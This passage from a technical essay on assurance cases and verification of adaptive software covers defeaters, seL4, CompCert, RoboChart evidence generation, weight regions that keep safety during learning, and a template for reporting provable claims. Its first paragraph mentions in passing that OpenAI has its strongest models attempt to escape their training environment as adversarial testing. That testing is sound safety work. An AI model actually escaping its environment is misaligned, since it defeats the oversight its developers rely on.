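One proposed safeguard is to include the doubts in the case. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, developers record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one. For the car, a defeater might be that the braking tests took place on level ground. For the racing car, it might have been that shiny walls look like open space to its LiDAR. Developers can only record the doubts they think of, so it helps to have someone else argue that the system will fail. OpenAI does something like this when it has its strongest models try to escape from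 its training environment.

Independent review is another safeguard, but it works only if the reviewers are thorough. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case for endorsing it without checking it properly. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. An aviation regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground, whereas OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as its reviewers.

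## What would methods need in order to support provable claims?

A reviewer can check a provable claim only if given everything the claim depends on. Researchers have shown how to supply most of this, though usually for small systems or for software that doesn't adapt.

### Notations with a defined meaning

Weyns and colleagues complained in 2012 that many authors invent a notation and assume it is sound. To fix this, authors have to define how each symbol affects the system's state, and then prove that their rules of reasoning never lead from true statements to a false one.

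The meaning of a small notation can be defined in a few lines. In the diagram of the web service, the arrow labelled "add server" had two possible readings. If the state is the load L and the number of servers n, the arrow can be defined as a step from (L, n) to (L′, n + 1), where L′ is at most L + 40 and every server carries an equal share of the load. An engineer who expected customers to stay on their old servers can now see that the diagram describes a different service.

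The proof about the service used one rule of reasoning, induction over the service's steps. This rule is sound, but engineers can apply it only if "step" is defined.

RoboChart, a language for describing robot software, shows that a practical notation can have a formal semantics. Its diagrams are based on a subset of the state machines that many software engineers already draw. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool translates the diagrams into CSP, a process algebra, and into the input language of the model checker PRISM. A third, simplified semantics lets engineers prove some properties in the theorem prover Isabelle. But engineers can combine results from these tools only if the three semantics agree.

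Requirements need a defined meaning too. Engineers who use this method can write requirements in the form "When A occurs, B shall also be seen". The formal version requires only that, after A, nothing except another A happens before B. If A is the detection of a dangerous gas and B is dropping a warning flag, a robot that detects the gas and then does nothing meets the requirement. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that B need never occur, but most people who read only the English sentence would expect it to.

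### From the model to the running code

A program refines a model if the model allows everything the program can do. If something never happens in the model, it then never happens in the program either. In the earlier web service example, a programmer made the service compare a ten-minute average with its trigger instead of the latest reading. An attempt to prove refinement would have failed because the program could skip adding a server when the model requires one.

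The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the part that controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof, checked by Isabelle, that its 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. It assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

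CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, deals with the same step for programs in general. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does only what the source program allows, provided that the source contains no undefined operations. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested many compilers on random programs. They found errors in CompCert's unproved parts, but none of the optimisation errors they found in the other compilers. CompCert applies fewer optimisations, so the programs it compiles run somewhat slower.

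Neither theorem limits how long a program takes to run, so a flight controller could compute the right command too late. CompCert also doesn't compile for graphics processors, which most large neural networks run on.

The proof effort for an adaptive system depends on whether adaptation changes data or code. A controller that adjusts its gain is a fixed program in which the gain is a variable, so one refinement proof can cover every update. A system that installs new code needs a new proof each time. Klein and colleagues reported that a simple new system call took a day to write and less than a person-week to re-verify, while large new features took one and a half to two person-years to re-verify. A system that installs new code every minute would have to re-verify it automatically, in seconds.

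Another option is to run the verified model directly, as ENTRUST and ActivFORMS do. Weyns and Iftikhar developed ActivFORMS partly because existing approaches did not address whether the feedback loop itself behaves correctly. Their virtual machine, which executes the models, has been tested but not proved correct. A proof that it executes every model correctly would also cover models that engineers install later, and the work on seL4 and CompCert suggests that such a proof is possible if the virtual machine is small enough.

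### Evidence generated from robot models

Engineers often verify a model once and then forget to repeat the work when the model changes. Yan and colleagues made verification part of writing the assurance case:

1. an engineer writes each requirement in a template, using the names of events in the RoboChart model;
2. a program turns the requirement into a formal assertion;
3. a verification tool checks the assertion against the model;
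4. another program adds the result to the assurance case, next to the claim it supports.

This approach was tried on four robots. The model checker FDR handles sequences of events, and PRISM handles probabilities. FDR can't handle the real-number parameters in the model of the underwater vehicle, so the theorem prover Isabelle was used for that model.

| Robot | States and transitions in the diagram | Tool | One of the requirements |
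|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 8 and 11 | PRISM | The chance of running out of power at any one office is below 50% |
| Painting robot | 7 and 10 | FDR | The voltage setting is zero when the power supply is off |
| Underwater vehicle's safety monitor | 5 and 18 | Isabelle | The monitor never deadlocks |
| Laptop-repair robot | 25 and 35 | FDR | The planner can reach the step in which it makes a plan |

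Generating the assertions and adding the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds per robot. An engineer takes five to ten minutes to fill in a template for each requirement, while writing the assertion and updating the case by hand would take four to twelve minutes, so the method saves little time at first. It saves more when the model changes but the requirements don't, because the remaining steps are automatic. For Isabelle, people still have to add the evidence to the case by hand.

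Even a small diagram can require a large model. The mail robot's eight-state diagram became a PRISM model with 643,972 states, because the tool also has to track details such as the robot's position and battery level. Checking the power requirement took about 42 seconds for each of the eight offices, or more than five minutes in total. Yan and colleagues suggest that an adaptive system could use their method to block unsafe adaptations and update its own assurance case. A robot would then have to wait more than five minutes before each change, or check a simpler model.

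The results also depend heavily on the choice of requirement. The mail robot could have a 12% chance of running out of power at each of the eight offices, meet the requirement at every one, and still have a 96% chance of running out somewhere.

The laptop-repair robot, which removes screws, is the most relevant case because it adapts when it finds a new type of screw. Its four requirements concern the feedback loop (for example, the loop's planner must never deadlock), and none covers whether the robot handles a new type of screw safely. The evidence for all four robots is about models, but the assurance cases use it to support claims that the software implements each requirement. To justify those claims, engineers would also need a refinement proof.

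### Adapting inside a proved region

The controller with the projected gain stayed safe because its engineers had proved the property for every gain from 0 to 2. Software can help find such limits. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) verifies a model reference adaptive controller with templates for its assumptions and guarantees and an algebra tool that solves the resulting formula.

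For the simple gain, the question would be which limits K keep the output kx between −10 and 10 for every gain k from 0 to K and every measurement x from −5 to 5. The tool eliminates k and x, which leaves the condition 5K ≤ 10, so K can be at most 2. In the worst case, the running time grows extremely fast with the number of variables, so the method suits a controller with a few gains better than a neural network.

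For networks, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute a region around the current weights in which every network meets the specification. The region can be a box, with an interval for each weight. The algorithm makes the region as large as it can while the bounds still prove the specification holds, because a box containing only the current weights would be valid but would prevent all learning. A program then projects each proposed update onto the region, as with the gain, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the new training data.

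If the specification concerns average accuracy, the guarantee is partly statistical, because engineers can measure accuracy only on a finite sample. Suppose they take 1,000 random examples that they didn't use to choose the region, and count an example as passing only if they can prove that every network in the region classifies it correctly. If 950 examples pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that every network in the region is at least 91% accurate on new examples from the same source.

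*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It starts with labels marking which actions could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. It then computes a box of weights within which the network ranks a safe action highest in every state where some action is unsafe. The network can learn a new task as long as its weights stay in the box. In tests on two simple grid games, networks trained this way kept their safe behaviour on the original task, while those trained with methods that only discourage changes to important weights sometimes lost it.

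This guarantee covers only the original task. If the new task has hazards in other places, the network may run into them. The guarantee also assumes the system always takes its highest-ranked action, so it doesn't cover the random actions a learner takes to explore.

With all these methods, the best weights for a new task may lie outside the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds other ways of preventing a network from forgetting old tasks. The other methods also restrict learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much better an unrestricted network would do on the new task. Limiting what a learner may do can seriously hurt its performance. Fulton and Platzer's restricted car controller, for example, was safe but usually fell too far behind.

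Preserving guarantees for more tasks also leaves the network less room to learn. Suppose the guarantee for the first task holds while a weight is between 0.8 and 1.2. Learning a second task moves the weight to 1.2, and the guarantee for that task holds between 1.1 and 1.3. To preserve both guarantees, the weight has to stay between 1.1 and 1.2. If a third task needs a weight of 1.3, the network can't learn it without giving up a guarantee. Tighter bounds can enlarge these regions but take more computation.

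### Combining methods

No single method meets all six conditions for a complicated system, so several researchers have proposed using methods together. Rouff, Buskens and colleagues (2012), in *The AdaptiV approach to verification of adaptive systems*, combine five:

- stabilisation science, which studies whether a system settles into stable behaviour;
- simulation on high-performance computers;
- compositional verification, in which engineers prove properties of the parts and derive a property of the whole;
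- traditional verification;
- monitors during operation.

They call the combination "a complete approach to verification and deployment of adaptive systems".

In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) was more cautious. He agreed that verification alone is too narrow, and showed why with a simulated robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. To prove that the robot finishes, he gave each state a score. Each unit of rubbish counts 1 on the ground and a half when the robot is carrying it. An uninspected square counts more than the most rubbish a square can hold. Picking up, dropping and inspecting all lower the score, and the robot never moves twice in a row without doing one of these. The score must therefore reach zero, at which point the grid is clean.

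But the robot can fail despite this proof. If the grid has no bins, the robot has nowhere to put the rubbish. If it wrongly believes that a clean square has rubbish, it keeps trying to pick up rubbish that isn't there, and the score never falls. If it wrongly believes that a dirty square is clean, it never goes there, but the score still reaches zero because Winikoff defined the goal by what the robot believes about the grid, not what is on it.

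Winikoff used tests to find such assumptions. He ran the program from 35,840,000 starting configurations of a four-square grid, which took 44 minutes. On grids with bins, 100 random tests found two of the four kinds of error that this search had found, and 1,000 found all four. He also ran a similar search on an abstract model to see whether it failed in the same situations as the program. This search found no errors once he required at least one bin and a robot that starts with no beliefs about the grid.

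These comparisons are good evidence, but they don't make the combined argument sound. A search of a four-square grid can't prove that the program matches the model on a larger one. The proof and the tests also shared an assumption that nobody drops new litter. If someone drops litter on a square the robot has already cleaned, the robot may finish with litter still on the ground, and neither the proof nor the tests would reveal this.

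A combined argument is sound only if it covers every case and uses a valid rule to join the results. The five methods in AdaptiV have different strengths, but that doesn't show that every failure would be caught by at least one of them. For example, a simulation may miss a rare failure that a monitor then detects too late.

Even proofs about each part of a system may not show that the whole system works. If engineers prove that a planner works if the monitor works, and that the monitor works if the planner works, both could still fail together. The argument becomes valid, by induction, if both work at the start and each proof shows that one part works at the next step provided that the other has worked so far. Tests don't combine in this way. Winikoff points out that engineers who test two stages separately don't know whether the first stage will leave the system in a situation in which they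 tested the second.

When a proof depends on assumptions that engineers have only tested, the result is a statistical claim. Suppose there are three assumptions, and for each the engineers have 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.1% of runs. They can then be at least 85% confident that the proof applies to at least 99.7% of runs. This calculation works even if the assumptions tend to fail together.

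### Publishing models, proofs and assumptions

A hidden assumption can go unnoticed for years, even in a published proof. Winikoff gives the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that remains. Programs calculated the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the result. The proof assumed that this sum was never too large for the computer to store. With ordinary 32-bit numbers the limit is about 2.1 billion, so positions of 1.2 and 1.4 billion break the program.

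When the proof appeared, computers didn't have enough memory for such a long list. The flaw became known only after someone reported a bug in the Java library. If the proof had stated the limit as an assumption, programmers could have checked it as computer memory grew.

Publishing models makes other checks possible. Yan and colleagues compared their generated assertions with handwritten ones from earlier work on some of the same robots, and the verification results agreed each time. They have published the models and other files for their case studies. Some network verifiers also produce proofs that a small program can check, and publishing such a proof means readers don't have to trust the original tool.

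Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same problems. For neural networks, problems with hidden counterexamples have exposed bugs in leading verifiers. Researchers who study self-adaptive software share example systems, including versions of the sensor network and the underwater vehicle described earlier. To test claims about adaptation, a benchmark would need sequences of updates, some of which break the claimed property in ways that only the organisers know. Companies may be unwilling to publish models of their products, so such a benchmark might not represent the most widely used systems.

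### Would these demands exclude the most useful systems?

Many useful adaptive systems couldn't meet these demands. Nobody can specify pedestrian recognition precisely, and an aircraft may most need to adapt when damage has taken it outside the conditions its engineers' proofs cover. Strict requirements may already be limiting the use of adaptive systems. According to the 2016 study for the FAA, adaptive software had seen only limited use in aviation, although research on it was active.

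Suppose that after a certain kind of damage, pilots lose 10% of aircraft with a fixed controller and 4% with an adaptive one that nobody can prove safe. Requiring a proof would then mean losing six more aircraft for every 100 damaged.

However, if such damage occurs on one flight in a million, the adaptive controller saves only six aircraft in every 100 million flights. It does more harm than good if it causes more than six losses in 100 million normal flights, and engineers can't rule out such a low rate by testing alone. A proof would be most valuable for a narrower property, such as that the controller can't adapt until sensors detect damage. Engineers could then use simulations to estimate how well it performs after damage.

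Winikoff recommends matching the level of assurance to the risk, an approach he takes from the computer scientist Daniel Jackson. A system that adapts a shop's product recommendations doesn't need a proof. The demands apply when engineers make a provable claim, or when a system is so dangerous that weaker evidence isn't enough.

### A template for reporting a claim

Authors could report a provable claim in six entries. The table gives these entries for SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, one of its two test games, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes.

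| Item | Entry for SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake |
|---|---|
| Property | In the original task, the agent never enters a hole |
| Model | A finite set of states and actions, with a label on every action that could lead into a hole at the next step |
| Method | Interval bounds over a box of network weights, which prove that the highest-ranked action is safe in every state where some action is unsafe |
| Link to code | The code is public, but the guarantee is about the network's weights, so users must show separately that the program and its rounding match the mathematics |
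| Environment assumptions | The labels are correct, the holes don't move, and the agent starts outside a hole and always takes its highest-ranked action |
| Permitted changes | Any update by any learning algorithm, provided that the program then moves the weights back into the box |

Of the entries in the table, the link to code needs the most further work. Moving the weights back into the box takes only a few lines of code, so engineers could verify that part with the methods used for seL4. The interval bounds need more care because they must hold for the rounded arithmetic of the computer that runs the network.
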